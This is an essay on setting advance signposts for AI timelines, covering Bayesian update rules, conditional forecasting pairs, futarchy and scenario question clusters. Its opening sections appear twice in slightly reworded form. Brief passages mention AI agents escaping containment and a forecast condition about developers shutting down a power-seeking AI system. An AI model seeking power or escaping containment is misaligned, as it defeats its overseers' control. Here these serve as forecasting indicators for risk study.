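# Setting signposts for AI timelines in advance: conditional forecasts, update rules, cruxes and wagers

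## What a signpost is and why it is fixed before the evidence

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach some stated level. The most important level in these debates is transformative AI, which would change the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Informed people disagree by decades about when it will arrive. New results should narrow this gap but often don't, because people work out what a result means only after seeing it. A signpost is an observable event that a forecaster names before anyone can observe it, together with a statement of how far it should move the forecast.

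The events of November 2026 show the problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The computer-checked proof ran to 17.4 million lines. The same day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, wondered how much longer anything people now take for granted would last. Two days later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof amazing but denied that it meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full breadth of human ability, had arrived "or anything like that". He stressed the months of human guidance and the special tools: Lean, a program that checks proofs, and a library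 of over two million lines of formal mathematics that has no counterpart in medicine. The proof reminded him of 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov and little else followed.

Both readings are coherent. But in these posts neither man cites an earlier statement of his own about how far such a proof should move an AGI forecast, so a reader can't tell whether each man formed his view from the evidence or interpreted the evidence in light of a view he already held.

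### The four parts

A complete signpost has an event, a deadline, a way of judging whether the event happened, and a stated effect on the forecast of an ultimate question. The ultimate question is the long-term question the forecaster cares about, such as whether transformative AI arrives by 2040. Many apparent signposts lack at least one of these parts.

A prediction can lack the effect. One commenter under Aaronson's post had bet a penny that somebody would resolve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. That wager had an event and a date, and mathematicians are decent judges of proofs. As the commenter describes it, though, only the penny depended on the outcome. A bare forecast that an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by some year also lacks the effect. Other predictions lack the deadline, so there is no day by which they can fail. Marcus counts the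 Riemann proof as bearing out his 2024 prediction, which he restates, with no date, as a claim that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a marking scheme, so it's already clear how a score will be judged, but people leave out what the score would mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can have long timelines and still expect the same scores as everyone else, because they think benchmarks reveal less about progress toward human-level AI. Epoch gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize. Two people who differ in this way could both predict a score exactly and still disagree about timelines as much as before.

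Warning signs tend to be looser still. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls what he and other skeptics would say twenty years earlier. Before any AI takeover, they said, we would see agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and machines solving Millennium Problems, the mathematics problems that carry million-dollar prizes. "Wake me up when *that* happens!" The skeptics had named events and a rough effect (panic), but they set no deadline, so a decade without those events didn't count against any view. They also hadn't chosen a judge, so when the events came, anyone who didn't want to change their mind could explain why each one didn't qualify.

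### How far a forecast should move

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. Its handiest form uses odds, where a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

In an invented example, a forecaster puts 25% on transformative AI by 2040. Her signpost is that by the end of 2028 an AI system will have run a mail-order business for twelve months without human help, with an outside auditor certifying a profit. She thinks this has a 60% chance of happening if transformative AI is coming by 2040, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the signpost is met, the likelihood ratio is 3, which raises her odds from 1:3 to 1:1, or 50%. If it isn't met, the two probabilities are 40% and 80%, so the ratio is one half and her odds fall from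 1:3 to 1:6, or about 14%.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. Marcus is treating the Riemann proof as evidence with a ratio near 1, while Aaronson is treating results of this kind as evidence with a ratio well above 1. They disagree about how likely such a proof would have been in a world where AGI is still far off. People could have answered that question in 2024, when they would have been much less tempted to pick the convenient answer.

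### Why a yes has to cost something

The forecaster above could not have decided that a yes would raise her forecast and a no would leave it unchanged. Write U for the ultimate question and E for the event. Either E happens or it doesn't, so the probability of U splits into two pieces:

P(U) = P(U | E) × P(E) + P(U | not E) × P(not E)

So today's forecast is the average of the two forecasts she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If one is above today's number, the other must be below it. Her chance of seeing a yes is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 30%. She therefore has a 30% chance of going up by 25 points and a 70% chance of going down by about 10.7. Multiplying each change by its chance gives 7.5 points up and 7.5 points down, so the expected change is zero.

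Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave this consequence of probability theory its usual name among AI forecasters. His example of someone violating it comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a virtuous one, because they held that witches dissemble. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Yudkowsky notes that anyone following a single case would hear only one of these arguments, which can sound reasonable on its own. We can test a person's reading of the Riemann proof by asking what they would have concluded if AI systems had spent years failing to find one. If Marcus thinks the proof reveals almost nothing about AGI, he is consistent as long as he would have thought the same about the failures.

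The principle allows you to predict which way your forecast will probably move, though people sometimes read it as ruling this out. Joe Carlsmith explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He discusses the probability of an AI catastrophe, not arrival dates, but the same arithmetic applies to any proposition. Suppose you are 80% sure that some future model will be "scary smart", and you would put catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your forecast today should be 42%. You then expect an 80% chance that it will rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32, so the expected change is zero.

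Carlsmith also points out that you should never think there is more than a 50% chance that your probability will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Suppose you put transformative AI by 2030 at 10%, but think it 60% likely that next year's models will push you to 20% or higher. Those cases alone contribute at least 12 points to the average of your possible future forecasts, so your forecast should already be at least 12%. Carlsmith thinks he made this sort of mistake himself when he published a figure of 5% for catastrophe by 2070. He later saw that it implied he would feel far calmer in the face of advanced AI than he actually expected to.

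People tend to overlook signposts that are not met, since things that fail to happen rarely make the news. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a senior staff member at an AI company who lengthened their timeline because reasoning models got much better at mathematics and coding during 2025 but still couldn't go and book a flight. Without a deadline, it is hard to say when a signpost has been missed and not just delayed.

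### The case for committing in advance

The first reason to write signposts down in advance is hindsight. Both probabilities in a likelihood ratio are claims about what one would have expected beforehand, but once a result is in, it starts to look inevitable. If it comes to seem certain under every hypothesis, both probabilities and their ratio move toward 1, and the evidence stops distinguishing between the hypotheses. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that history books mislead us in a related way, by laying out the signs that turned out to matter. One of his examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901, two years before the first flight, that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky picked his anecdotes for their drama, but they do show that people close to the work can misjudge how soon it will succeed.

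Selective reading can distort a forecast even when the forecaster's memory is accurate. Any large result has dozens of features, and people can choose which to emphasize. The Riemann proof relied on a gifted human guide and a specialized proof checker, which suggests longer timelines. But it also followed an AI proof of a weaker version that, by Aaronson's account, already carried most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory, and that run of progress suggests shorter ones. A forecaster who has said in advance which features count has less room to pick the ones that fit a preferred conclusion.

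Definitions can also shift. Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that they ever doubted the latest feat and promise to reconsider after the next one. To counter this, he imagines sending the news back twenty years and asks whether his younger self would have called it the start of an AI singularity. This is a good question, but hindsight makes it hard to remember accurately what one used to think, so a dated note written at the time would work better.

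Some goalpost-moving is legitimate, though. Yudkowsky points out that the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Deep Blue's win was some evidence of progress in AI, but much stronger evidence that chess needs less general intelligence than people had assumed. I think forecasters should account for this in the likelihood ratio before the event, by including the chance that somebody finds a shortcut when they estimate the probability of a yes in the slow world.

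## What a signpost is and why it is fixed before the evidence

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach some stated level. The level that matters most in debates about timelines is transformative AI, which would change the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Informed people disagree by decades about when it will arrive. New results should narrow this disagreement but often don't, because people work out what a result means only after they have seen it. A signpost is an observable event that a forecaster names before anyone can observe it, together with a statement of how much it should change the forecast.

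The events of November 2026 show the problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The computer-checked proof ran to 17.4 million lines. The same day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, wondered how much longer anything people now take for granted would last. Two days later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof amazing but denied that it meant the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full breadth of human ability. He stressed that the proof took months of human guidance and relied on special tools, including Lean, a program that checks proofs,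 and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that has no counterpart in a field like medicine. The proof reminded him of 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov and little else followed.

Both readings are coherent, but in these posts neither man cites an earlier statement he made about how much such a proof should change a forecast of AGI. A reader therefore can't tell whether each man formed his view from the evidence or interpreted the evidence in light of a view he already held.

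### The four parts

A complete signpost has an event, a deadline, a way of judging whether the event happened, and a stated effect on the forecast of an ultimate question. The ultimate question is the long-term question the forecaster cares about, such as whether transformative AI arrives by 2040. Many apparent signposts lack at least one of these four parts.

Some predictions name an event and a date but no effect. One commenter under Aaronson's post had bet a penny that somebody would resolve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. Mathematicians are decent judges of proofs, so the bet could be settled, but as the commenter describes it, the outcome decided only who won the penny. A bare forecast that an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by some year also lacks an effect. Other predictions lack a deadline. Marcus counts the Riemann proof as bearing out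 his 2024 prediction, but as he restates it, the prediction was that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, with no date by which it could have failed.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a marking scheme, so forecasters don't need to decide separately how to judge the result. But people leave out what the score means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can have long timelines without expecting slower benchmark gains, because they think benchmarks reveal less about progress toward human-level AI. Epoch gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize. Two people who differ in this way could both predict a score exactly and still disagree about timelines as much as before.

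Warning signs tend to be even less precise. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, he and other skeptics would say that before any AI takeover we would see agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and machines solving Millennium Problems, which are mathematics problems with million-dollar prizes. "Wake me up when *that* happens!" The skeptics named events and, roughly, the effect those events should have (panic). They set no deadline, so a decade without such events didn't count against any view. They also named no judge, so when the events came, anyone who didn't want to change their mind could explain why each one didn't qualify.

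### How far a forecast should move

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. Its handiest form uses odds, where a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

In this invented example, a forecaster puts 25% on transformative AI by 2040. Her signpost is that by the end of 2028 an AI system will have run a mail-order business for twelve months without human help, with an outside auditor certifying a profit. She thinks this has a 60% chance of happening if transformative AI is coming by 2040, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 3, which raises her odds from 1:3 to 1:1, or 50%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or one half, and her odds fall to 1:6, about 14%.

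A ratio of 1 does not change the forecast. Marcus in effect gives the Riemann proof a ratio near 1, while Aaronson gives results of this kind a ratio well above 1. Much of their disagreement is about how likely such a proof would have been if AGI were still far off. Both could have answered that question in 2024, when they would have been much less tempted to pick the answer that suited their views.

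### Why a no must count too

The forecaster above could not have decided that a yes would raise her forecast and a no would leave it unchanged. Write U for the ultimate question and E for the event. Either E happens or it doesn't, so the probability of U splits into two pieces:

P(U) = P(U | E) × P(E) + P(U | not E) × P(not E)

Today's forecast is thus the average of the two forecasts she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. If one is above today's forecast, the other must be below it. In her case, the chance of a yes is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 30%. She has a 30% chance of going up by 25 points and a 70% chance of going down by about 10.7 points. The expected rise and the expected fall are both 7.5 points, so they cancel.

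Eliezer Yudkowsky named this piece of probability theory in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). His example of reasoning that violates it comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a virtuous one, because witches dissemble. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Yudkowsky notes that anyone following a single case would hear only one side of this reasoning, which can sound reasonable on its own. We can test someone's interpretation of the Riemann proof by asking what they would have concluded from years of AI systems failing to find one. If Marcus thinks the proof reveals almost nothing about AGI, he is consistent as long as he would have thought the same of the failures.

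The principle allows you to guess which way your forecast will move, though people sometimes think it doesn't. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains why. Its numbers are for the probability of an AI catastrophe, not for arrival dates, but the arithmetic is the same for any proposition. Suppose you are 80% sure that some future model will be "scary smart", and you would put catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your forecast today should be 42%. You can be 80% confident that it will rise by 8 points, but there is a 20% chance that it will fall by 32, so the expected change is zero.

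Carlsmith also derives a limit that is easy to apply to timelines. You should never think there is more than a 50% chance that your probability will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Suppose you put 10% on transformative AI by 2030, and think it 60% likely that next year's models will push you to 20% or higher. Those cases alone contribute at least 12 points to your average future forecast. The remaining cases can't contribute less than zero, so your forecast should already be at least 12%. Carlsmith thinks he made this sort of mistake himself when he published a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070. He soon saw that this figure implied he would feel far calmer in the face of advanced AI than he actually expected to.

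People tend to forget that a signpost can also resolve to "no", since things that fail to happen rarely make the news. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, describes a senior staff member at an AI company who did notice, and who lengthened their timeline because reasoning models got much better at mathematics and coding during 2025 without becoming able to go and book a flight. Without a deadline, it is hard to say whether something has failed to happen or just hasn't happened yet.

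### The case for committing in advance

Hindsight is one reason to write down expectations in advance. Both probabilities in a likelihood ratio describe how strongly one would have expected a result beforehand, but once the result is known, it starts to look inevitable. If it comes to seem certain under every hypothesis, both probabilities move toward 1, so does their ratio, and the evidence counts for less. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that history books mislead us in a related way, by laying out the signs that turned out to matter. In 1901, two years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that it was fifty years away. Yudkowsky's evidence is a handful of anecdotes like this one, which can't establish how often people misjudge how far off a technology is, but do show that working on it doesn't prevent the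 mistake.

Selective reading can distort forecasts even when the forecaster's memory is accurate. Any large result has dozens of features, and each person chooses which to emphasize. The Riemann proof involved a gifted human guide and a specialized proof checker, which makes it weaker evidence of fast AI progress. But it also followed an AI proof of a weaker version of the same conjecture, which suggests progress is fast. A forecaster who has already said which features count has less room to choose among them afterward.

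Definitions shift as well. Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that they ever doubted the latest feat and promise to reconsider after the next one. He instead imagines sending the news back twenty years and asks whether his younger self would have called it the start of an AI singularity. This is a good question, but hindsight makes it hard to remember what one used to think, so a dated note of one's views would be more reliable.

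Some goalpost-moving is legitimate, though. Yudkowsky points out that the first impressive tasks machines can do will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Deep Blue's win was some evidence of progress in AI and a lot of evidence that chess needs less general intelligence than people had assumed. Forecasters should account for this in the likelihood ratio before the event, by including the chance that somebody finds a narrow shortcut in the probability of a yes in the slow world.

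### The objection that nobody knows which signs matter

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI luminaries, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered answers: a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60% on these puzzles. Within months, scores jumped unexpectedly but did not reach 80%.

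Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that there was no worked-out model behind the confident talk. The silence is also a problem for anyone who wants to set signposts, because if experts struggle to say what two years will rule out, they will struggle to say which events would matter for a question decades away. Yudkowsky makes this objection in his essay, arguing that before a big development people "don't know which signs are which", and that every sign short of AGI itself will stay open to dispute.

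The method behind a result can also matter more than the result. Deep Blue and AlphaGo both beat human champions, one at chess and the other at Go, but when Yudkowsky read how DeepMind had built AlphaGo, he concluded that it relied on much more general techniques than Deep Blue had. Marcus (2026), a skeptic, wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI's system could be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean with no generality at all, and that the company had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. Some camps may also expect nearly the same near future. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* reports that even the *AI 2027* camp agrees that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Many results before that point would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two views.

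The best reply is to treat the commitment as a default. Suppose the mail-order business makes its profit, but the accounts show that nearly all of it came from one lucky bulk order. Our forecaster had promised to move to 50%, but she can stop at 35% if she writes down why and asks herself whether she would have let one unlucky order excuse a failure to make the profit. Carlsmith says explicitly that nobody owes consistency to their past views at the expense of being reasonable now, and that sometimes the thing to do is say "oops". With a written record of her exceptions, she and others can see if they all shrink updates she would have disliked.

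This doesn't fully answer the objection. Evidence that nobody thought to list will still arrive, and people will have to weigh it with ordinary judgment. Signposts make less of the forecast depend on after-the-fact interpretation. They reduce it more when the chosen events have a high value of information, meaning that their outcomes would move the forecast a lot.

### Where the idea comes from

This practice is similar to pre-registration in science, where researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Yudkowsky says scientists write down their experimental predictions in advance to avoid the accusers' habit of counting every outcome as proof.

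*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions under a plan, find the ones that could fail, and watch them using signposts, each defined as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". Dewar and colleagues admit that most of the difficulty comes from the word "clearly". In an exercise on the Army's future, they found good signposts for technological change, such as demonstrations of new weapons. But they looked hard and found no single incident that would show that the Army no longer kept global order. United Nations intervention in one conflict would prove little, and so would intervention in three out of four. This is a discouraging precedent for transformative AI, which is defined by economic and social change.

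Their success story, taken from a book by Peter Schwartz, is about the oil company Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform whose economics depended partly on Western Europe limiting its purchases of Soviet gas. Its planners asked what a thaw would look like and identified people who might lead one, among them Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Agenbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Agenbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. This was a strikingly successful prediction, but Schwartz gives no details of what Shell then did.

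In *Assumption-Based Planning*, his later book on the method, Dewar gives the example of a dinner on a restaurant patio, where a morning forecast of rain is the signpost and moving the table indoors is the response. He concedes that no planner can foresee every way a plan might fail, and aims only at the major uncertainties. His signposts call for action, while a forecaster's signpost has to come with a number. Intelligence analysts also use a version of signposts. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA manual, recommends "indicators or signposts of change" partly because an agreed list can make disputes between analysts less personal. It is less clear whether any of this improves judgment. A RAND review of such structured techniques found that the intelligence agencies had made little effort to check.

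## Conditional forecasting questions and how to read them

A conditional pair is two forecasts of the same event, one assuming that some earlier event happens and the other assuming that it doesn't. As before, C (for crux) is the earlier event and U is the ultimate question, so the two forecasts are P(U | C) and P(U | not C). If they are far apart, at least one outcome of C would move the forecast of U a long way.

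The forecasting website Metaculus began offering such questions in February 2023. It calls C the parent and U the child. In the example in Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the parent was Microsoft's search engine Bing having at least 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child was the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, falling below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters on the site gave the child a 56% chance if the parent happened and 44% if it didn't. Two people can agree on the chance of each event and still disagree about how the events are connected. Epoch AI found this kind of disagreement between Eli Lifland and Mechanize over benchmarks. Metaculus later allowed the child to be a quantity, so a forecaster could give a distribution of arrival years for each branch, but the parent still has to be a yes-or-no question.

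### Checking that the numbers fit together

As in the mail-order example, today's forecast has to equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each branch. It's easy to break this rule when you choose the numbers one at a time. For example, someone might put 30% on transformative AI by 2040. His crux is whether, by the end of 2029, AI systems will have run a research lab for six months without human help, and he gives that a 50% chance. If it happens, he would put 60% on transformative AI by 2040, and if it doesn't, 20%. The weighted average of those two forecasts is 40%, which is inconsistent with his forecast of 30%.

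At least one of his numbers is wrong, but the rule doesn't show which. He could raise his overall forecast to 40%. He could keep it at 30% and cut the chance of the automated lab to 25%, if he now thinks such a lab is further off. Or he could lower the 60% to 40%, if he decides the lab would matter less than he thought. If he had started with an overall forecast of 15%, no probability for the lab would have made his numbers consistent, because an average can't be lower than both of the numbers that go into it.

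Karger, Kuusela and colleagues ran checks of this kind on a large survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) for economic forecasts, both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. When someone's conditional forecasts clashed with their overall one, the researchers invited them to revise, but the group results barely changed. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, prefers to treat a clash as information. In the post's example, someone starts at 10%, considers both outcomes of a related question, and ends up at 13%, which suggests that the first number left something out. This seems the better approach while a person is still working out a timeline, though published forecasts should be consistent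 with each other.

The same arithmetic helps with conditional dates. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. A person who held both views would put 80% × 50%, or 40%, on AGI by 2050. The experts' later date, 2065, had a 75% conditional chance, which makes 60% overall. The unconditional even-odds year therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, so quoting 2050 as the experts' median leaves out the condition.

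### Voided branches and long waits

Only one branch of a pair comes true. Metaculus scores the forecast for that branch and ignores the other. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, refund trades on the branch that doesn't come true. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025) gives the example of a contract bought for 12 cents. The buyer gets the 12 cents back if the condition fails, and receives either a dollar or nothing if it holds. Under both systems, nobody can show that a forecast for the failed branch was wrong. A forecaster who is fairly sure that C won't happen therefore has little reason to think hard about what would follow if it did.

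The surviving branch may also take a very long time to settle. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament that ran for little more than a year. By contrast, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions that opened in August 2024, closes in July 2100. Its ultimate question is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, so it measures beliefs about catastrophe, not about when transformative AI arrives. The series pairs that question with each of four indicators from a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Conditional Trees* (2024). The play-money prediction market Manifold offered a version too, and at one point the prices in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* implied these chances of the catastrophe:

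| Condition | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, AI systems shut a sizable share of a country's people out of their assets, elections, housing or the like | 34% | 8% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Before 2050, developers shut down an AI system because it was seeking power | 45% | 13% |
| AI kills over a million people before 2050, and the policy response is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

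These prices fail the coherence test. The revenue row requires an overall probability between 5% and 13%, and the power-seeking row requires one between 13% and 45%. Only 13% satisfies both, and only if revenue is certain to keep doubling and nobody will ever shut down a power-seeking system. The last row isn't a true pair, because Manifold's "no" branch also assumes that AI has killed a million people and so leaves out every world without such a disaster. Very few people had traded in this market, so hardly anyone was correcting the prices, and they are weak evidence of what anybody believes.

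If revenue does keep doubling until 2030, the forecasts for the other branch will never be scored, and the remaining ones can't be scored for seventy years. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether forecasters move to the numbers they said they would. This wouldn't test whether the forecasts were accurate. Timelines questions are easier to score because a question about 2040 has a shorter wait, and a yes wouldn't mean that nearly everyone who could collect on a bet had died.

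### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal claim

P(U | C) is the chance of U in worlds where C happens. Those worlds may differ from other worlds in many ways besides C. Metaculus notes in its advice on writing conditional pairs that a single factor may drive both events, and McCaslin and colleagues didn't require a causal link between their indicators and extinction.

The difference changes the answer in the following hypothetical case. Suppose the crux is whether the United States will pass a law by 2029 that requires a license for very large AI training runs, and the ultimate question is whether transformative AI will arrive by 2040. AI progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow. Fast progress alarms legislators, which makes the law more likely. The law itself delays AI somewhat, lowering the chance of transformative AI by 10 percentage points at either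 speed.

| Progress | Chance of the law | Transformative AI by 2040 with the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Slow | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Someone who hears only that the law has passed should become 80% confident that progress is fast. Her forecast for transformative AI then rises from 35% to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42%. If she hears instead that the law has failed, it falls to 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20, or 28%. The law's passage is therefore evidence that transformative AI is coming sooner, even though the law's only effect is to delay it.

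A legislator deciding how to vote, who knows no more than she does about the speed of progress, needs different numbers. His vote for the law doesn't make progress faster, so the chance of fast progress stays at 50%. The chance of transformative AI by 2040 is then 30% with the law and 40% without it. If he wanted to slow AI down but relied on her conditional forecasts, he would mistakenly vote against the law.

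A forecaster who only wants to read signs can therefore ignore causes, as long as she accounts for what she already knows. If she already knows that progress is fast, the news that the law has passed should lower her forecast to 50%, because her forecast already reflects the common cause and only the law's own effect remains. The four pairs in the Metaculus series have the same limitation, since each shows how to read one sign alone, not two together.

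Published conditional forecasts tend to be read as causal claims. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 5% if it is rapid. The institute describes its scenarios as a way to "partially identify the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress". Some of the gap probably is causal, because forecasters explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. But a world with rapid progress may also have more reckless companies, or governments in a tighter race, and these would raise the risk at any speed. Karger and colleagues are more careful about a similar gap. Their economists expected 55.0% of American adults to be in the labor force in 2050 after rapid AI progress and 59.2% after slow progress,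 but they warn that the difference isn't a cleanly identified effect of AI capabilities.

### The dispute over markets as decision tools

The distinction matters most for futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to govern by conditional markets. People would trade on some measure of welfare under each policy, and the government would adopt the policy with the better price. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an early version of the objection, using an example in which whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea influences both whether Hillary Clinton wins the US presidency and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack. Traders put the chance of an attack at one in three if she wins, although her winning does nothing to cause one. Dynomight made the same point in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation* and returned to it in 2025, arguing that even a flawless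 conditional market would give decision makers the wrong quantity.

Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), mentions a fix that he and others had already noted: using prices conditional on random decisions. In the licensing example, Congress could let a lottery decide whether the law passes in a small share of cases and cancel all bets in the rest. The lottery's result wouldn't depend on the speed of AI progress, so traders would price transformative AI at 30% with the law and 40% without it, which are the numbers the legislator needs. This works in principle, but Congress would sometimes have to pass or reject a major law by lottery. Canceling most of the bets would also give traders less reason to do careful research.

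*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes a different change, which avoids having to void and refund bets. Traders would buy shares in combinations of decision and outcome. In the licensing example, "law and transformative AI" would cost 21 cents and "law but no transformative AI" 29 cents, while the same two outcomes without the law would cost 14 and 36 cents. The four prices add up to a dollar, and dividing 21 by the 50 cents for the two combinations with the law gives the same 42% as before. Because this change doesn't address causation, the 42% is still useful for reading the law as a sign but not for choosing a policy.

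Hanson makes a good case that an institution willing to randomize can fix the problem. But ordinary conditional pairs on AI involve no randomization, so anyone using them to choose a policy should first ask what else would differ between the two branches.

### Question clusters

A single pair of conditional questions links one near event to one distant one. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposed linking whole scenarios to groups of near-term questions that would help tell the scenarios apart, and having good forecasters answer them. The proposal combines two methods. Tetlock's research had shown that some people forecast geopolitical events well, but that even the best do little better than chance three to five years out. Scenario planners look much further ahead, but they don't attach probabilities to the futures they describe.

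Their example starts from four futures that RAND imagined for China in 2050, from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". Questions for the triumphant future included whether China would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America. Forecasts on a cluster of questions can warn policymakers before any of these events happens, for example if the estimated chance of a Chinese takeover of the island rises from 10% to 20% and the other forecasts move in the same direction. Scoblic and Tetlock want the questions to be varied, so that the overall picture doesn't depend too heavily on any one event. But they don't say how far each answer should change the probability of a scenario, which is the fourth part of a signpost.

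Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a version of this in its Foretell project. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) described three worlds for 2025 that differed in how tense US-China relations were and how well the AI industry was doing. It broke each world down into predictors, such as rising tensions, and each predictor into measurable quantities, such as trade. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered to forecast these quantities. CSET compared the crowd's forecast with a projection of the historical trend. For 2021, the crowd expected US-China trade to be $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the projection's confidence interval, $156 billion, gave a "trend departure" of 0.9. Averaging the departures for four such measures gave 0.6 for rising tensions.

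The preliminary results favored the two worlds with rising tensions. But the largest departure from trend by far, 5.2, was for remote software jobs, which pointed to the world with falling tensions. A departure from trend measures surprise, but not how much likelier the surprise is in one scenario than in another. Page and colleagues had to judge that themselves, and they warned that combining the predictors into one score would mostly add error. CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis* found early signs, from 16 resolved questions, that the crowd could spot departures from trend. This is encouraging about the forecasts but doesn't test their link to the scenarios. In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a larger forecasting program for the US government.

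Some newer question clusters are directly about AI timelines and give people dated events to watch. In *Forecast AI 2027*, ChristianWilliams (2025) announced a Metaculus series on the milestones of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI agents start to automate AI research in 2027. The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, worked with Metaculus on questions for two scenarios set in 2035 (*Two new AI futures mapped out*).

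The big conditional surveys of 2025 and 2026 mostly take the speed of AI progress as the condition and ask what would follow, which is the reverse of a timelines signpost. The condition is also somewhat ambiguous. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) points out that the underlying question in the institute's panel survey was what share of panelists would later pick each scenario as the best match. "Rapid progress" therefore means that the rapid scenario was the closest of three descriptions, even if parts of it did not come true.

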